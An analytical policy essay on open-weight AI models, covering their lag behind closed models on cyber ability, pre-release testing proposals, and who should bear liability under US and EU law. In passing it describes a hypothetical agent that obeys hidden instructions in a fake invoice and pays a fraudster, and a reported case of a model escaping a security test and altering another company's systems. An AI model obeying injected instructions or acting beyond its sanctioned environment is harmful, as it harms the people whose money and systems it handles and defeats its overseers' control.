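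Open models now trail closed ones by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a general index of ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap seems to be longer for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months that summer for an earlier version, GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* includes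 a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it, at roughly half the price.

The NTIA took nine months after the executive order to publish its report, even though the report recommended no restrictions. All current estimates of how long open models will take to arrive are shorter than that. A government that waits for public evidence before it starts to consult will probably finish after the open models have arrived.

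It could gain time by testing closed models before their release, since Raschka notes that companies may reach these scores privately before the public sees them. Defenders can also use that time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to selected organisations. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Less than six months after the announcement, the same researchers judged that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind.

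### Which findings newer evidence has overtaken

The NTIA wrote that no model of the time, open or closed, gave people more help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction than the information already on the internet did. It warned that this could change as models got better at reasoning through many steps.

Models have improved at this since, but the newer evidence on open models mostly concerns which questions they will answer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in mid-2026 and reported in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that it answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison. CAISI did not grade whether the answers were correct. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) describes a similar demonstration in which a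 researcher at the non-profit CivAI asked an open Chinese model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the instructions would have worked.

Neither example refutes the 2024 finding, because a model that complies with a request can still give wrong information, and knowing how to make a weapon is only part of making one. But the finding described models that are now more than two years old, so it is poor evidence that today's models are safe.

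The report's cyber findings have held up less well. In 2024 the NTIA called the added risk from open models unclear, suggested that AI might only continue existing trends in hacking, and thought that phishing and similar tricks might be the largest near-term danger. The Firefox attacks and Irregular's simulations went well beyond phishing. An open model can now carry out much of a technical attack on its own, so the agency's ranking of the dangers is out of date.

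Whether open models have caused much more *harm* is still in dispute. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits a claim he made more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. He had said that little had changed, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed in October. Lambert, a defender of open models, largely stands by his view, but he admits to being nervous and is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He points out that finding a flaw is one stage of an attack. The Firefox attacker, for instance, still has to get people to visit the website.

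The October disclosures don't show how much harm GLM-5.3 added, because researchers who look for flaws in order to fix them also disclose what they find. Measuring the added harm would require data on how many attacks succeeded and which models the attackers used.

### Testing before release

In July 2026, Anthropic published Amodei's reply to the industry's open letter. He opposed a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. But he addressed the timing problem by calling for mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intended. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

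The letter's signatories had argued that wide access helps defenders. Amodei thought it at least as likely that attackers would gain more. In biology, for example, he said a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even at the pace of the American Covid vaccine programme. He wanted testing to decide such questions.

Amodei's proposal reverses the order of the NTIA's plan. The agency would have let developers publish while the government gathered evidence of added risk. Amodei would have the developer of a capable model produce evidence before publishing. Given how little time is now left, that seems the better order for the most capable models, even though Anthropic would gain if its open competitors had to wait.

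The tests would have to suit open models, though. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained-in safeguards switched on and described its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model. A useful test before an open release would also cover a tampered copy, as Casper and colleagues recommend. Amodei conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means persuading China. He did not say what should happen to a model that fails.

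In August, MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, addressed the narrower question of whether government reviews of advanced models should cover open-weight ones. The Trump administration had begun a voluntary review that "apparently" left them out. MacCarthy called a ban on open models a terrible idea, but saw no reason to exempt them from review. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test because of a tester's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of version 1.2, which MacCarthy argued was no reason to test that version less rigorously.

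Opponents reply that reviewing an open model is pointless when users can remove its guardrails in minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip the safety features from closed models by fine-tuning them. That is true, but the argument is not very strong, because the developer of a closed model can monitor fine-tuning and cut off the customer. A better answer is that a review can measure a model's capabilities, which is more important if users can remove its guardrails.

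He also thinks the government could enforce a ban on a model that failed its review, because people get weights from hosts like Hugging Face or run them on the big cloud services, and both are subject to American law. A ban would stop most businesses from using the model, but not everyone. As the NTIA noted, Mistral once released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central owner whom the government could order to remove it.

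It is unclear whether the exemption still stands. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also described the White House framework as reportedly not covering open models "so far". MacCarthy called the programme secretive and wrote that little was known about it, which makes the exemption hard to confirm. A proposed ban seems to have failed, since Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that Washington debated one over the summer and decided against it.

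The government does examine some open models after release. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and tested it on its own servers, then assessed GLM-5.3 in September. CAISI can use these tests to warn defenders, but the tests come too late to affect the decision to publish.

### The defenders' answer

Defenders of open weights reply that delay also does harm, because security teams need these models too. Their strongest example is the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, after which commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs. Hugging Face turned to the open model GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

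The NTIA's first comparison supports the case when applied to benefits. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without a vendor's permission and keep its logs on its own machines. Selective access to a closed model, such as Anthropic gave with Mythos Preview, might have helped as much, but only if Hugging Face already had that access when it was attacked.

The model's permissiveness also helps attackers. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building software exploits. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls Delangue's claim overstated and says that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face has engineers who could set up a large model during an emergency, but most hospitals would have to wait for someone else to build and install the defence.

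## Who should pay when a released model causes harm

The NTIA left open how rules should apply to each layer of AI, so the claim that liability belongs downstream has to rest on ordinary law and economics. In a hypothetical case, a two-person bookkeeping firm builds an agent on a free open-weight model and lets it pay clients' bills. A fraudster emails a fake invoice containing hidden instructions, and the agent sends the fraudster $300,000 of a client's money. The fraudster disappears, and the firm has only $40,000 and no insurance, so the client loses the other $260,000 unless it can legally recover the money from someone else.

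### Negligence, defects and other people's crimes

Someone is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and another person suffers harm as a result. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would probably prevent. Suppose the bookkeeping firm could pay $1,000 a year to have a person approve large payments, and this would remove a 1% chance each year of losing $300,000. The expected loss is $3,000 a year, so the firm would be careless to skip the check. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) favours this approach for AI because it focuses on the people who design, test and maintain a system.

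Under product liability law, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful, but plaintiffs in the United States who claim a design is defective often have to show that a safer one was feasible. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, let alone model weights that someone downloaded for free.

Someone else's later crime can break the link between a careless act and the harm, but usually not when the risk of that crime is what made the act careless. A landlord who ignores a broken lock, for example, can be liable for a burglary. Hidden instructions are a well-known danger for agents, so the fraud would not automatically excuse the firm or the releaser. Stripping a model's safeguards is also foreseeable. But the client would still have to identify a reasonable step the releaser could have taken that would have prevented the loss.

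None of this requires a new statute. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* points out that tort law, the body of law on compensation for harm, already applies. But the client would face another obstacle, because American courts often reject negligence claims between strangers when the loss is purely financial.

### The case for sparing releasers

A company that sells bookkeeping software built on an open-weight model can estimate what claims will cost and add that to its price. A developer that releases a model for free has no price to raise. It may never learn that the bookkeeping company exists, and it can't tell how many copies of its model are used to move money and how many to write birthday poems. It earns nothing from most of those copies but could face a claim over any of them, so its safest course might be to stop publishing weights.

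The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, warns that insurers may refuse to cover AI developers if juries wrongly decide that a safer design was feasible. The richest companies could pay claims themselves, but their smaller competitors might not be able to. Among developers of open models, liability could then drive out university labs and startups while Meta carries on.

Some legislators have tried to go further than ordinary tort law. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, California, New York and three other states have sought to codify or expand developers' liability for what others do with their models. A bill in the US Senate would have made AI providers liable when users broke securities law with their tools, unless the providers had taken reasonable preventive steps. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’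 Securities Violations* called the proposal bad economics and bad law, and suggested that policymakers were drawn to wealthy defendants.

Meta wanted responsibility divided along the chain. In its 2024 comments to the NTIA, it compared generative AI to a camera and wrote that "people ultimately are responsible for how to use that tool". The remark comes from a passage on copyright, so it is weak evidence of Meta's views on accidents. Meta did not ask for immunity there or say who should pay if a deployer can't.

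Mozilla campaigns for open models, but Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, told US senators to be sceptical of claims that only the application layer, where downstream deployers work, needs regulating. Surman (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, gave the example of a mental health company that fine-tunes a large lab's model and whose chatbot then gives harmful advice. Some faults, such as bias or a tendency to make things up, come with the model, and its developer can usually fix them better than the company can. Others arise from the setting in which the company uses the model.

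Surman therefore wanted liability spread along the whole chain. He also asked for a "proportionate approach" to open source, so that fear of lawsuits would not paralyse community projects. He distinguished a small non-profit research group from a large technology company that releases models as part of its business strategy. He was asking for leniency towards some releasers, which is compatible with making Meta pay for a fault it could have fixed.

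### Why a gift can still create liability

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, law professor Bryan Choi (2026) disputes the assumption that releasing a model for free brings legal protection. Choi traces this assumption to charitable immunity, an old doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits, which Choi calls discredited. Ordinary tort law doesn't let charities harm people with impunity, and Choi argues that the public benefit of open models likewise doesn't excuse their developers from taking due care.

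*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares donated code with donated food and blood. Choi notes that under judge-made law, it made no difference to liability that tainted food was a gift. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. A 1996 US federal law, for example, shields people who donate food in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent or cause harm on purpose. A similar rule for open models could protect a university lab that made an honest mistake while leaving a company that hid an alarming test result open to liability.

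Choi has a good answer to the argument that releasers earn nothing, but a weaker one to the argument that they can't foresee every use, because a court would still have to decide what reasonable care required. Suppose the releaser of the bookkeepers' model had found in testing that it obeyed hidden instructions in half of all emails, and published it without a warning. The client could reasonably argue that the releaser was careless. But if the releaser had trained the model to resist such attacks and published an honest failure rate, the bookkeepers' decision to let it pay large bills unsupervised would look like the main cause.

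Even a successful claim might not cover the client's full loss. Suppose a court found the firm 80% at fault and the releaser 20%, leaving aside the missing fraudster. In some American states, each defendant pays only its own share. The client would get $60,000 from the releaser and the firm's last $40,000, which together make up a third of the $300,000 loss. In other states, the client could collect whatever the firm can't pay from the releaser, which would then owe $260,000 despite being only 20% at fault. Releasers have good reason to fear the second rule, since many of the people who build on their models will have little money.

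Compulsory insurance for firms whose agents handle other people's money seems better for this case. The bookkeepers know what their agent can do, so an insurer could price the risk, and might well charge less if a person approved large payments. The client would recover the money without proving anything about how the developer trained its model. Insurance would work less well for a disaster too large for any insurer to cover, or for harm done by someone who never intended to buy a policy.

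### When a rule for deployers lowers safety

Liability and regulation also affect how much care people take before any harm occurs. If the law makes only deployers responsible, developers may leave more of the safety work to them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this problem with a mathematical game.

The simplest version has two players. A developer of a general-purpose model goes first and brings it to a safety level *g*. A specialist then adapts the model for some market and raises its safety to a final level *S*. Customers pay *r* for each unit of final safety. The developer receives a share *d* of that revenue, and the specialist keeps the rest. The cost of safety work rises with the square of the effort, so each improvement costs more than the one before. The numbers *a* and *b* set how expensive the work is for each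 player:

- Developer's payoff = *d* × *r* × *S* − *a* × *g*²
- Specialist's payoff = (1 − *d*) × *r* × *S* − *b* × (*S* − *g*)²

Before play starts, a regulator can set a minimum for *g*, for *S* or for both. Either player can walk away, and then both get nothing.

If *r*, *a* and *b* all equal 1 and the players split revenue evenly, each earns 0.5 per extra unit of safety. Each adds safety until the next increment would cost more than it brings in. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.50.

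Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist to deliver a final level of at least 0.40, which the product already exceeds. The developer can now do nothing, because the specialist must reach 0.40 anyway. The developer then collects half of 0.40, or 0.20, at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it made before. The specialist does more work than before for a much smaller profit, and the product is less safe.

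| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, a minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 for the specialist alone lowers safety. A lower minimum has no effect, since the developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing. A minimum above 0.50 raises safety, but the developer does only enough to keep the specialist in business, and the specialist makes no profit. Rules for both players can leave both better off than no rules, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed revenue split that gives both players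 something, some weak downstream rule will backfire.

That last condition matters for open weights because a releaser who earns nothing from copies has a revenue share of zero. With no share, the developer in this game adds no safety, with or without a rule. The specialist keeps all the revenue and reaches 0.50 alone, so a weak downstream rule has no developer contribution to undermine. The backfiring result is therefore a stronger argument against downstream-only rules for closed models than for free ones.

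Real releasers do invest in safety, though, as Meta did with extra training for Muse Spark Open. They may want to protect their reputation or sell other services to people who use the model. If a releaser's reward depends on how safe the finished products are, that reward resembles a share of revenue, and the releaser might do less for safety once the law requires deployers to do more.

The game also assumes that customers will pay for safety. If they paid half as much in the example, the range of rules that backfire would be half as wide. The game treats one player's safety work as a perfect substitute for the other's, although no deployer can filter a model's original training data. Its specialists always obey the rule or leave the market, whereas criminals do neither. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer adds that the game does not measure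 any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. The game is best read as a warning to check how releasers will respond when the law puts a duty on someone else.

### How California and the EU divide the duty

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The bookkeepers' accident would have been far too small to count as critical harm.

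The duty extended to modified copies, which the bill called "covered model derivatives". Someone who modified a model replaced the original releaser as its developer only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that computing and money, so the original releaser would have remained responsible for taking care over almost every altered copy.

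Meta and Hugging Face opposed the bill. Meta objected partly that it would expose releasers to legal risk for changes they couldn't control. This objection has some merit, but the bill required releasers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee every copy. It required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. Choi welcomed the duty of care as a step towards judging the people who build AI, but argued that courts could hear negligence claims against them without such a law. Newsom objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

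The EU's AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Developers are exempt from both duties if they release the model's weights under a free and open-source licence and publish information about its design and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

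The exemption also depends on the definition of open source, which *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) calls ambiguous. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that restricts commercial use doesn't qualify. Meta attached limited commercial terms to Muse Spark Open, so the model may well fall outside the exemption even though anyone can download it.

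Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier generally becomes a provider with its own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. The modifier is then responsible only for what it changed. Few modifiers will come near this threshold, since fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. As under California's bill, someone could remove every safeguard and stay well below the limit. Breaches of the AI Act can lead to fines, but the Act doesn't set out who compensates a victim.

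The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm caused by products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Hyperdimensional writes that Europe's software liability rules cover no AI systems, but this seems to confuse the directive with a separate AI liability proposal that the Commission withdrew.

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for the software's defects, not the volunteer who wrote it. This is the clearest example of a law that puts liability downstream. However, a releaser who supplies a model commercially can be liable as the maker of a defective component, alongside the company that used it. Charging a price makes the supply commercial,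 and so can collecting personal data in exchange. It is less clear how courts will treat a large company that releases models for free to help its wider business, the kind of releaser Surman thought deserved less leniency.

The bookkeepers' client would get nothing under the directive. It compensates individuals for death, injury, and damage to private property or data, and a business that loses money to a fraudster has suffered none of these. Suppose a small firm's agent controlled home heating, and a defect in the free model made it turn off a family's heating, causing their pipes to burst. The family could claim from the firm without proving carelessness. If the firm was bankrupt and a non-commercial lab had released the model, the family might still go unpaid. The directive allows EU countries to set up compensation schemes for such victims but doesn't require them to.

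### Regulating thousands of modifiers

Duties on downstream developers would also be hard to enforce because there are so many of them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that Hugging Face already hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The people who modify models range from hobbyists to multinationals, and some are criminals. A regulator would struggle to monitor them all. Small firms that couldn't afford to comply might close, or ignore the rules and hope nobody noticed.

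Well-meaning people who modify a model may not know that they have weakened a safeguard. A victim suing for negligence would also find it hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. This difficulty may be why Williams and colleagues found few verified cases of a modified model causing harm.

Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance for everyone, and would require original developers to consider how others might modify their models. They concede that many possible duties for original developers, such as monitoring customers, are impractical for open models. They would add legal duties for modifiers, and only for a few of them, if modified models continued to cause harm. A modifier would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable if it had knowingly and significantly changed a regulated model's safeguards, or had another reason to think it had made the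 model too dangerous.

This test is better targeted than a limit on computing power because it would cover a modification that removes safeguards using little computation. It would work for a company with an office and a reputation, but someone who uploads such a model under a false name is unlikely to register, so regulators would probably have to ask the host to take the model down.
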